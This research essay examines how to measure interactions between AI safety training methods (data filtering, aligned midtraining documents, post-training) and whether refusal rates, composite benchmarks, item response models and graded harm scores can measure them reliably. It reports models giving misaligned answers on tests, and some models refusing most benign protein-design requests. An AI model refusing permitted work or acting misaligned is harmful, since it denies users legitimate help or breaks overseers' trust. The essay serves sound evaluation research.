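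Without the no-harm assumption, the limits are much wider. The documents alone leave 9.2% of questions unsafe. In principle, filtering could make all of these safe while making 4.2% of the others unsafe, so the conjunctive share could be as high as 9.2%.

The general test also detects redundancy if we swap safe answers for unsafe ones and the presence of a method for its absence. If the misalignment rate with neither method exceeds the sum of the two single-method rates, some prompts are unsafe with neither method and safe with either one alone. Subtracting the rate with both methods from that excess gives a minimum share of fully redundant prompts, which are also safe with both methods. This minimum is 44.7 − 30.9 − 9.2 − 4.2 = 0.4% on the article questions and 39.6 − 21.7 − 5.9 − 4.0 = 8.0% on the textbook questions.

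| | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive, no harm assumed | 0 to 5.0% | 0 to 1.9% |
| Redundant, no harm assumed | 8.8 to 13.8% | 16.0 to 17.9% |
| Conjunctive, harm allowed | 0 to 9.2% | 0 to 5.9% |
| Redundant, harm allowed | 0.4 to 44.7% | 8.0 to 39.6% |

For the article questions, the case for redundancy depends almost entirely on the no-harm assumption. For the textbook questions, there is evidence of redundancy without that assumption, since 8.0 is more than three times its rough standard error of 2.5. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether the disposition is measured in percentage points or log-odds, because it concerns which questions each model gets right.

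Errors in the rates carry over to all these limits. The upper limit of 5.0% on conjunctive article questions has a rough standard error of 1.4 points, so a true limit of 7% or 8% would not be surprising. The lower limit of 8.8% on redundant questions has a standard error of 2.6 points. These standard errors reflect only variation across question formats.

### Is the no-harm assumption believable?

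Before post-training, filtering and the aligned documents each lowered average misalignment, whether or not the other was used. The no-harm assumption requires this, but the averages can't confirm the assumption. For example, filtering could fix the answers to 10% of questions and spoil the answers to another 5%, and the average would show only a 5-point improvement.

The sign change after post-training is a reason to doubt the no-harm assumption. The model that saw aligned documents during midtraining went from 6.0% misaligned to 24.2%. If the questions had stayed the same, at least 18.2% of the answers would have gone from safe to unsafe, and a small change in format is unlikely to explain a rise that large. An experiment that includes post-training as a factor therefore can't use the no-harm formula. The sign change doesn't refute the limits on filtering and documents, which describe models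 before post-training, but it does show that a method developers use to make models safer can make many individual answers unsafe.

Filtering may also do harm. After post-training without a system prompt, adding filtering to the documents raised misalignment from 13.2% to 15.6%. If neither factor did harm, only error could explain this rise. The evidence is weak, because the rise of 2.4 points is only slightly larger than its rough standard error of 2.1, and filtering lowered misalignment under all three system prompts.

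Results from a personality questionnaire support the same conclusion. Tice and colleagues found that, before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on negative traits such as narcissism. They think it probably had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave, which pushed its answers closer to random. They also suggest that a model with little exposure to AIs in high-stakes situations may not know why some actions are harmful. Such a model could easily get some questions wrong that the unfiltered model got right.

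A modest amount of harm from filtering would not raise the upper limit on conjunctive questions much. If filtering spoils 1% of the questions that the documents had made safe, it must repair 6.0% to produce the observed gain of 5.0 points, so the limit rises from 5.0% to 6.0%. The redundancy limits are less stable, because filtering can also do harm when the documents are absent.

### Giving every prompt to all four models

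Medical researchers need these inequalities because they can observe each patient under only one combination of treatments. If a patient took both drugs, researchers can't observe what would have happened had that patient taken neither. VanderWeele and Richardson call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* explains that, without an assumption like no harm, two risk factors give nine classes of cause to estimate, and the data provide at most four independent numbers.

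However, a researcher can give the same prompt to all four models, and no model's answer affects another's. The researcher can then see each prompt's type directly, without needing an inequality. Researchers can count the conjunctive prompts, the redundant ones and the ones that a method spoiled, which also checks the no-harm assumption.

Tice and colleagues have released their models and test questions, so anyone with modest computing resources could do this for filtering and added documents without any new training. The 2,671 article questions in eight formats make 21,368 prompts, and running them on four models would produce 85,472 short answers. The count would replace the range of 0 to 9.2% for conjunctive questions with a single figure for these four models.

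Researchers would learn more from a table of all 16 types than from the four rates, but they would still need to separate stable types from types that arise by chance.

### When the same prompt gets different answers

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may answer a prompt safely on one attempt and unsafely on the next. VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic counterfactuals and stochastic sufficient causes*, address the corresponding problem in medicine, where each person has a probability of an outcome, rather than a fixed outcome, under each combination of exposures.

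Counting types from one answer per model can be badly misleading. If all article questions were equally difficult, each would have a 55.3% chance of a safe answer with neither factor, 69.1% with filtering alone, 90.8% with documents alone and 95.8% with both. With independent draws, 26.9% of questions would then look redundant and 1.2% would look conjunctive. Filtering alone would appear to turn a safe answer unsafe on 17.1% of questions, even though it makes a safe answer more likely on every one.

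One remedy is to make each model always choose its most likely answer. This gives every prompt a definite type, but it brings back a cut-off, at 50%. For example, if a prompt's log-odds of a safe answer are −2 and each method adds 1.5, the chance of a safe answer is 12% with neither method, 38% with either one alone and 73% with both. Under the most-likely-answer rule, the prompt is conjunctive, because the chance is above 50% only with both methods. If the models instead sample their answers from these probabilities, the prompt fails the general test, because 73% is less than 38% + 38%.

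Estimating the four probabilities separately for each prompt is usually better. Researchers can do this from repeated answers or, on a two-choice question, from the probabilities the model assigns to the two options. If p₁₁ exceeds p₁₀ + p₀₁ for a prompt, that prompt passes the general test by itself. With thousands of prompts, some will pass by chance, so researchers should select the passing prompts using one batch of answers and confirm them using another.

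If the average rates over a whole test pass, at least one prompt must pass too, because an average can't be positive when every term is zero or negative. The proof therefore still holds when outcomes are random, but "safe only with both" becomes "more likely to be safe with both than the sum of the two single-method probabilities".

### When the same recipe gives different models

A type describes how four particular models answered, and another run of the same recipe might fail on different prompts.

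Two models with the same misalignment rate can still differ on many questions. Suppose that filtering does nothing once the documents are present, but that two runs of the same recipe differ on 10% of questions, with each run misaligned on half of them. Filtering would then appear to repair 5% of questions and spoil another 5%. The apparent repairs alone would equal the largest conjunctive share that the no-harm assumption allows on the article questions.

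The natural check is to train two models in the same cell and count the types between them as if they had received different training. Any "repairs" in that comparison are noise. Tice and colleagues had only one run per cell, and a second full set of four models would cost about $140,000 at their prices. But they saved and tested their models every 2,000 steps during midtraining, which allows a partial check without more training. A prompt whose result keeps changing between neighbouring checkpoints is unlikely to have a stable type. This check doesn't capture differences between separate runs.

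Results from the model with neither factor need particular care because it began from another project's checkpoint and, as Tice and colleagues found, had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position. If this model fails a question for an unrelated reason and the other three answer it correctly, the two methods will look redundant on that question. If its true misalignment rate on the textbook questions were 8 points lower, the evidence for redundancy without the no-harm assumption would disappear. Comparing answers across the eight formats helps detect position bias. An unsafe answer that appears only when the aligned option comes second probably reflects this bias, while unsafe answers in both orders are better evidence about the model's disposition.

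### The shares depend on the prompts

The share of conjunctive prompts depends on the test as well as on the training methods. Here is a made-up test before and after a researcher doubles its size by adding prompts that every model answers safely.

| | Original test | With easy prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with neither | 0% | 50% |
| Safe with either one | 10% | 55% |
| Safe with both | 50% | 75% |
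| General test, p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ | +30 | −35 |
| Interaction in points | +30 | +15 |

The general test goes from a clear pass to a clear failure, even though the training and the answers to the original prompts haven't changed. The interaction in points is halved but stays positive, so a researcher willing to assume no harm would still detect the conjunctive prompts. VanderWeele and Richardson prove that a joint dependence found in one population can't disappear when the population grows, but adding easy prompts can hide it from the general test. A researcher can therefore run the test separately on groups of prompts, as long as the groups are based on something other than the answers under test, such as topic or difficulty on an earlier model.

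Choosing prompts by how a model answered them is riskier. Safety researchers often collect prompts that a baseline model has failed. If those failures were partly bad luck, all the models, including the baseline, will do better on a new attempt. Reusing the baseline's original answers will therefore make both methods look more effective than they are. Sampling new answers from the baseline removes this bias.

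The number of prompts matters less for estimating the share of conjunctive questions than for estimating a log-odds interaction near a ceiling. If 5% of the 2,671 article questions were conjunctive, the standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points, assuming the questions are independent. But a precise estimate from these questions wouldn't carry over to other tests, since the same four models already have different limits on the article and textbook questions.

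## Which safety measures can tell a real dependence from a measurement artefact?

The same four models can look more or less redundant depending on the prompts, so researchers should check that a measure is suitable before they use it to look for interactions. It needs four properties:

- Scores have room to move in every cell. If the best cell is close to 100%, nobody can see how much the second method added.
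- The link between disposition and score preserves order and is the same in every cell. Training on test-like scenarios breaks this link, because scores rise while behaviour elsewhere stays the same.
- The score reflects one attribute. If it blends several, two methods can each improve a different attribute and still appear to interact.
- Each test item works the same way whatever the training, so that two models with equal dispositions have the same chance of passing it.

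A measure with all four properties supports conclusions that depend only on order, such as a crossover or a match between doses. Conclusions about the size of differences also need an argument for the choice of scale.

### Refusal rates and Youden's J

A high refusal rate can mean that a model recognises danger or that it refuses nearly everything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set keeps the task the same but changes the target protein. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The study ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models.

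Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones, measured how well each model told the two apart. J is 1 if a model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both at the same rate.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
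| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, and Grok 4.20 is seventh. Ranked by J, Grok is first and Kimi drops to thirteenth because it also refused nearly all the benign requests.

J also depends on which prompts count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues calculated a second version of J using 15 prompts with explicitly harmful aims. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922, while GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.379 to 0.064.

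J detects blanket refusal, but it can also introduce interactions as artefacts. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for benign requests and 2 for dangerous ones. The model refuses when the score is above a threshold, and each of two training factors lowers that threshold by 1.

| | Threshold | Benign refused | Dangerous refused | J |
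|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 0.48 |
| One factor | 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.68 |
| Both factors | 0 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 0.48 |

Each factor raises J when used alone and lowers it when added to the other. This is a crossover, so no order-preserving change to J removes it. Yet the factors have additive effects on the threshold, and the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart never changes. Signal detection theory measures that ability with d′, the difference between the z-scores of the two refusal rates, which is 2 in every row. But d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, and it is infinite if one of the rates is 0% or 100%.

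The same problem affects the fall in J between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which Weidener and colleagues call a regression in calibration. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so any increase in caution could only lower J. The borderline prompts don't help much, because Anthropic's models refused all of them except some about writing bioinformatics scripts. The extra refusals hinder researchers with harmless requests, but Opus 4.7 may be as good as Opus 4.5 at judging which requests are riskier.

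Refusals can also come from outside the model. On the 15 explicitly harmful prompts, every refusal from an Anthropic model came from a content filter in the company's service. An experimenter has to test the model without such filters to measure the effect of a training method.

### One score for several attributes

Many safety scores average over several tests. Stewart and colleagues audited HELM Safety, a collection of five datasets from Stanford, and examined the four that could plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Three of them (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest) were saturated, with average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, varied enough for them to analyse item by item. An average over all four datasets would therefore change little even if a training method had a large effect on HarmBench.

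The same audit produced the earlier finding that HarmBench reflects several dispositions. The researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the results from 81 models and 398 items, predicted the other 20%, and repeated this with five random splits. Their main criterion was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model assigned to the observed result, so lower is better. The last column of the table converts log-loss into a typical value of p.

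| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One ability (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, by type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-ability model beat the best one-ability model in all five splits. Stewart and colleagues prefer it to the seven-ability model because it predicts almost as well with fewer parameters. The abilities for direct requests and for requests within a longer scenario had a correlation of 0.79, while the copyright ability had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with them. They suggest that the copyright correlations are lower because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Copyright doesn't fully explain the advantage of using several abilities, since two abilities still predicted the non-copyright items better than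 one (0.278 against 0.293).

A blended score can show an interaction between methods that never affect the same attribute. Suppose half of a test consists of direct requests and half of copyright requests, and an untrained model passes 50% of each. Preference training raises the pass rate to 90% on direct requests only, and filtering does the same on copyright requests only. The overall pass rate is 50% with neither method, 70% with either one and 90% with both. The interaction is zero in percentage points but +0.50 in log-odds. Neither half has an interaction on any scale, because only one method affects it.

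Researchers disagree about how many attributes safety tests measure. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations from five developers on harmful prompts in ten languages. The strongest shared pattern in the results had an eigenvalue 7.4 times that of the next, and they conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through one mechanism. On a second dataset the ratio was 3.3, barely above their cut-off of 3.

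Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight benchmarks with up to 192 models. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and a similar test had correlations with OR-Bench-Hard of between −0.67 and −0.77. If a composite score included both kinds of test, a method that made a model more cautious would raise one part of the score and lower the other.

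Much of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. Zhang and colleagues used only harmful requests, whereas the eight benchmarks also covered truthfulness and harmless requests. For an experiment on training methods, it matters more that both studies compare released models. Developers usually train several safety behaviours together, so these behaviours may be correlated across models even if a single training factor could change one without the others. An experimenter can check whether a factor does this by calculating the interaction separately for each type of item.

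### Item response models

The statistical models in these studies are item response models, which educational researchers developed to analyse exams. They estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question at the same time. In a safety test the test-takers are AI models, the questions are prompts, and a safe answer counts as correct. The two-parameter version gives the probability of a safe answer as

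P(safe) = Λ(a(θ − b)),

where Λ is the logistic curve, θ is the AI model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. The discrimination determines how quickly it rises from there. If θ is 1 above b, the probability is 88% on a prompt with a = 2 but only 62% on a prompt with a = 0.5. The Rasch model is the special case in which every prompt has the same discrimination.

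For research on interactions, the main advantage of θ is that it doesn't depend on how many easy prompts a test contains. When an experimenter compares differences in θ across the four cells, pooling easy and hard prompts no longer creates an interaction by itself. But this works only if the logistic curve is right for each prompt.

In the two-parameter model, each pass counts in proportion to the prompt's discrimination (a), so a model that passes one prompt with a = 2 gets a higher ability estimate than a model that passes two prompts with a = 0.5. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates. Replacing pass rates with abilities can therefore change the order of the models, which could create or remove a crossover. The Rasch model avoids this when every model answers the same prompts, because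 ability then always rises with the total score. But it assumes that all prompts have equal discrimination, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that this assumption failed on all eight of their benchmarks.

Estimating difficulty and discrimination also takes many more models than most training experiments produce. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, the 25 AdvBench prompts that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Someone with four experimental models would have to take the estimates for each prompt from a larger pool of other models and assume that they hold in all four cells.

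### When training changes how an item works

Psychometricians call the failure of that assumption differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when members of two groups respond to it differently despite being at the same level of the attribute (Wallin and Huang, 2026, *Differential Item Functioning*). DIF is uniform if the gap in log-odds is the same at every level, and non-uniform if the gap changes with the level. A difference in average scores is not itself DIF, because one group may have more of the attribute.

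Stewart and colleagues looked for DIF in HarmBench by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and compared pass rates on each item within each band. Their main test flagged 13 of the 398 items, but only one when they matched models separately on direct, scenario and copyright requests. Most of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from matching models on a single score that combined the three types. For example, if one developer's models were unusually good at refusing copyright requests, they would pass those items more often than other models with the same overall score. But matching within each type can hide a real difference between developers, so the lower count doesn't prove that the items are fair.

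They also compared closed models with open-weight models. The two groups' average scores were far apart, at 0.776 and 0.507, but the test flagged no items.

In an alignment experiment, the groups are the cells, and training itself can cause differential item functioning (DIF). In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) studied the equivalent problem in medicine by combining 24 antidepressant trials, with 5,313 patients and a 17-item depression scale. The drugs reduced depression on average, but the standard deviation of the effect across items was nearly as large as the average effect. The benefit was systematically larger on six items, including depressed mood and guilt, that other researchers use as a shorter scale.

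This variation can look like an interaction when a treatment has larger effects on easier or harder items. Gilbert and colleagues simulated drug trials in which the drug's effect did not depend on a patient characteristic measured at the start. The usual analysis still found an interaction if the drug had larger effects on symptoms that patients reported more or less often. The interaction disappeared when they allowed the drug's effect to differ between symptoms in the analysis.

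In an invented example, the log-odds of a safe answer without either training method are −0.5 on the easy half of the prompts and −4.5 on the hard half. Filtering adds 4 to the log-odds on every prompt. Preference training adds 1 on average, either as 1 on every prompt or as 2 on one half and nothing on the other. The gains in the table are the increases in the overall safe rate from preference training.

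| Prompts that preference training helps | Gain without filtering | Gain with filtering | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts equally | 13.2 | 13.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard prompts only | 3.2 | 22.0 | +18.8 | +1.21 |
| Easy prompts only | 22.0 | 1.3 | −20.7 | −1.02 |

In all three rows, the two methods are exactly additive in log-odds on every prompt. When preference training helps only with hard prompts, its benefit seems to depend on filtering, because models without filtering fail nearly all the hard prompts with or without preference training. When it helps only with easy prompts, the methods seem redundant, because filtered models already pass nearly all the easy prompts. Calculating the log-odds interaction separately for easy and hard prompts would reveal the artefact, because the interaction would be zero in both halves.

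It is harder to say how much training changed the disposition itself. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, on which the log-odds differ between two groups by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose these are the effects of preference training on five prompts. The disposition may not have changed, and the last two prompts may have become easier for some other reason. Or the disposition may have risen by 0.8, while the first three prompts became harder by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.2. Both explanations predict the same answers, so collecting more data wouldn't show which is right.

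Psychometricians usually decide between such explanations using anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups. If the first prompt is an anchor, the first explanation is right, and if the fifth is an anchor, the second is right. Without known anchors, a researcher might assume that most prompts work the same way, which also favours the first explanation. Zhang and colleagues chose anchors from their data by keeping prompts with safe rates between 5% and 95%, then picking the 40 that differed least between English and the other languages. This is a reasonable way to start, but it would fail if training changed most of the prompts in the same way.

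More elaborate statistical models don't fully solve the problem either. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) describes a simulation in which a treatment raised a latent attribute by an average of 2. A hierarchical item response model recovered this effect when it was the same for every individual, but was substantially biased when the effect varied. In an alignment experiment, the individuals are repeated training runs, and the effect of a training method will probably vary between them too.

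### Comparing transcripts after scores saturate

Two models that pass every item may still solve them differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether full transcripts contain useful information that the scores miss. The researchers divided model releases into six-month periods and tried to predict the abilities of the models in each period from those of the period before. They treated an item as saturated if the three best earlier models all solved it. A language-model judge saw only correct solutions to saturated items and compared them in pairs. The researchers used the earlier models to convert these judgements into predicted abilities, then compared the predictions with the new models' actual abilities on harder items.

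Across 16 new models and four subjects, pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for predicting that each new model would be as able as the average earlier one. When the judge scored transcripts one at a time instead of in pairs, the error was 1.01, so most of the gain came from direct comparison. Among the four subjects, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

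The method was much less accurate on a new kind of model. In early 2025, developers began releasing many reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In mathematics, the average squared error was 6.20 for five of these models and 0.24 for three older-style models. The judge underestimated all five reasoning models. Hiding their reasoning from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, which was still large.

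The study measured capability, so its method is untested for alignment. A judge could in principle compare two safe answers and decide, for example, which model came closer to choosing the unsafe option. But the capability study could calibrate its judge on harder tasks with known answers, and there is no comparable reference for a model's disposition. Training could also change the transcripts without changing the disposition. The added documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues showed AIs explaining their aligned choices, so models trained on them might write similar explanations and get higher scores from the judge. The link between disposition and score would then differ between cells, much as the link between capability and score differed between older models and reasoning models.

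Even a good judge would only rank the models. Converting its preferences into distances requires a further assumption, such as that the log-odds of one model winning a comparison equal the difference between the two models' dispositions.

### Graded harm scores

A graded score can reveal differences that don't appear in refusal rates. On the dual-use prompts from Weidener and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 had almost the same refusal rates (0.4% and 0.0%). But Llama complied fully 98% of the time, while R1 complied fully 59% of the time and gave hedged or incomplete help 36% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial help on 64% of its attempts.

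Whether partial help is safer depends on what it contains. Weidener and colleagues note that it could range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to harmless related information. If a scale puts both in the same category, even the order of its categories is doubtful. Their scale also has a category for answers with no useful content, such as ones that stop too early, and this category doesn't belong at either end of the scale.

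Graded scores leave more room below the ceiling than pass-or-fail scores only if some answers receive intermediate grades. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate answers from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), and most ratings were at the two extremes. A statistical model that used all the grades ranked the AI models in the same order as one that used only pass or fail, so Zhang and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as safe and the rest as unsafe. Stewart and colleagues also reduced a five-point scale to pass or fail, partly because 81 models were too few to reliably estimate the extra boundaries between grades for every item.

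Averaging the ratings assumes that each step represents an equal amount of harm, and rounding can create interactions of its own. If we assume only that the categories are in the right order, we can compare the cells at every cut-off. Suppose that preference training raises the shares of answers rated at least 2, 3, 4 and 5 with filtering, and lowers all four shares without it. The average rating then shows a crossover however far apart the categories are. If the direction of the effect varies between cut-offs, the conclusion depends on the spacing of the categories.

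### Probabilities instead of single answers

A model that passes a prompt once may pass it 60% or 99.9% of the time, and repeated sampling distinguishes these cases. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers per prompt after simulating models that differed in only one attribute. The strongest pattern in the simulated results accounted for 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten, so single answers can make one attribute look like several.

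On two-choice questions like those from Tice and colleagues, a researcher with access to the model's weights can read the probability of each option directly. This makes it much easier to distinguish models that almost always choose the safe option. A model that chooses it with probability 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9, compared with 9.2 for a model at 99.99%. The difference is visible on a single question, whereas detecting it from sampled answers would take many thousands of samples.

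But these log-odds also depend on how confident a model is in general. Suppose filtering raises the log-odds of the safe option from 1 to 2, and preference training doubles all of the model's log-odds without changing which options it prefers. With preference training, filtering then raises the log-odds from 2 to 4, so its effect appears to have doubled. Halving the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's sampled answers are, also doubles the log-odds between the options. Zhang and colleagues found consistently higher rates of unsafe answers at higher temperatures.

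Keeping the temperature the same in every cell doesn't prevent training from changing confidence. Researchers can check for this by including two-choice questions unrelated to safety. If preference training also doubles the log-odds on those questions, greater confidence is a likely explanation for the interaction. Reading probabilities is also harder with reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer depends on the preceding reasoning. Researchers have to average over many reasoning attempts, which takes much of the computation that sampling would.

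The option probabilities show how a model answers a question about behaviour, but the model might act differently as an agent. Differences in log-odds are meaningful only if the two-choice format reflects the model's disposition and confidence stays stable across cells. Otherwise, the probabilities can be used at most to rank the cells.

### Harder prompts and larger samples

Researchers can also keep an ordinary pass rate and choose prompts that leave more room. In a two-parameter item response model, the statistical information that a prompt gives about a model's ability is

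a²P(1 − P),

where P is the probability of a safe answer. The factor P(1 − P) is the one that makes near-perfect scores imprecise, so if discrimination is equal, prompts with a safe rate near 50% are worth the most.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this formula to build short tests. They selected prompts using 75% of their models, tested them on the other 25%, and repeated this with 20 random splits. For refusal strictness, the error in estimating the full result was 0.047 with 25 selected prompts and 0.062 with 25 random ones. For contextual harm, selection barely helped (0.065 against 0.067).

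An experimenter could similarly use other models to choose the prompts, and fix the list before training the experimental models. This avoids the false gains that come from choosing prompts the baseline happened to fail. The list should cover a range of difficulties, because a prompt on which the worst cell scores 50% may be close to 100% in the best cell. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that prompts useful now may not be informative for future models.

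They also tried adaptive tests, which choose each prompt based on a model's earlier answers. About ten prompts were enough to estimate scores on some benchmarks fairly well. But the models in the four cells would answer different prompts, so the comparison would depend heavily on the estimated difficulties and on those difficulties being the same in every cell. A fixed list is safer for studying interactions.

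Harder prompts may not measure the same attribute as easier ones. A request in a rare language could be hard because the model's safety training doesn't carry over, or a model could appear safe because it didn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for the Grok models and found that about 2% of responses showed the model had misunderstood, too few to explain why those models were less safe in English. Difficult HarmBench items may also test how well a model remembers copyrighted texts. A harder prompt list therefore needs the same checks for blending and DIF as the original test.

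If the easy prompts are the ones that matter, a study needs a very large sample instead. In the RefusalBench test with 15 explicitly harmful prompts, seven models each refused on all 75 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for each refusal rate still extends down to 95.1%, and it is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the five attempts at each prompt were independent.

A large sample with enough failures in every cell can support conclusions about both the order and the ratio of failure rates. But it doesn't remove scoring artefacts or differential item functioning (DIF), and inferring a difference in disposition from low failure rates still relies on the far tail of the assumed curve relating disposition to failure rate.

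None of these measures has all four properties without further checks.

| Measure | Room to move | Same link in every cell | One attribute | Items work alike | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Often little | Not if filters intervene | Mixes caution and recognition of danger | Needs checking | Order of caution |
| Youden's J | Little once dual-use refusals reach 100% | No, it can fall as caution rises | Same mix | Needs checking | Benefits and costs on the chosen prompts |
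| Composite score | Little if most parts are saturated | Depends on the parts | Rarely | Needs checking | Overall ranking |
| Item response ability | Good if some prompts are hard | Assumes a particular curve | Testable | Testable with many models | Differences, if the model is right |
| Pairwise judging | Good for capability | Failed for early reasoning models | Unknown for alignment | Unknown | Order, once validated for alignment |
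| Graded harm score | Good if intermediate answers are common | Depends on the judge | Needs checking | Needs checking | Order, or differences if steps are equal |
| Option probabilities | Good | Not if confidence changes | Needs checking | Testable with anchor prompts | Order, or differences if confidence is stable |
| Hard prompts fixed in advance | Good if difficulty varies | Needs checking | May add other attributes | Needs checking | Order, or differences on a justified scale |
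| Very large samples | No extra room, but more precision | Needs checking | Needs checking | Needs checking | Order and ratios of failure rates |
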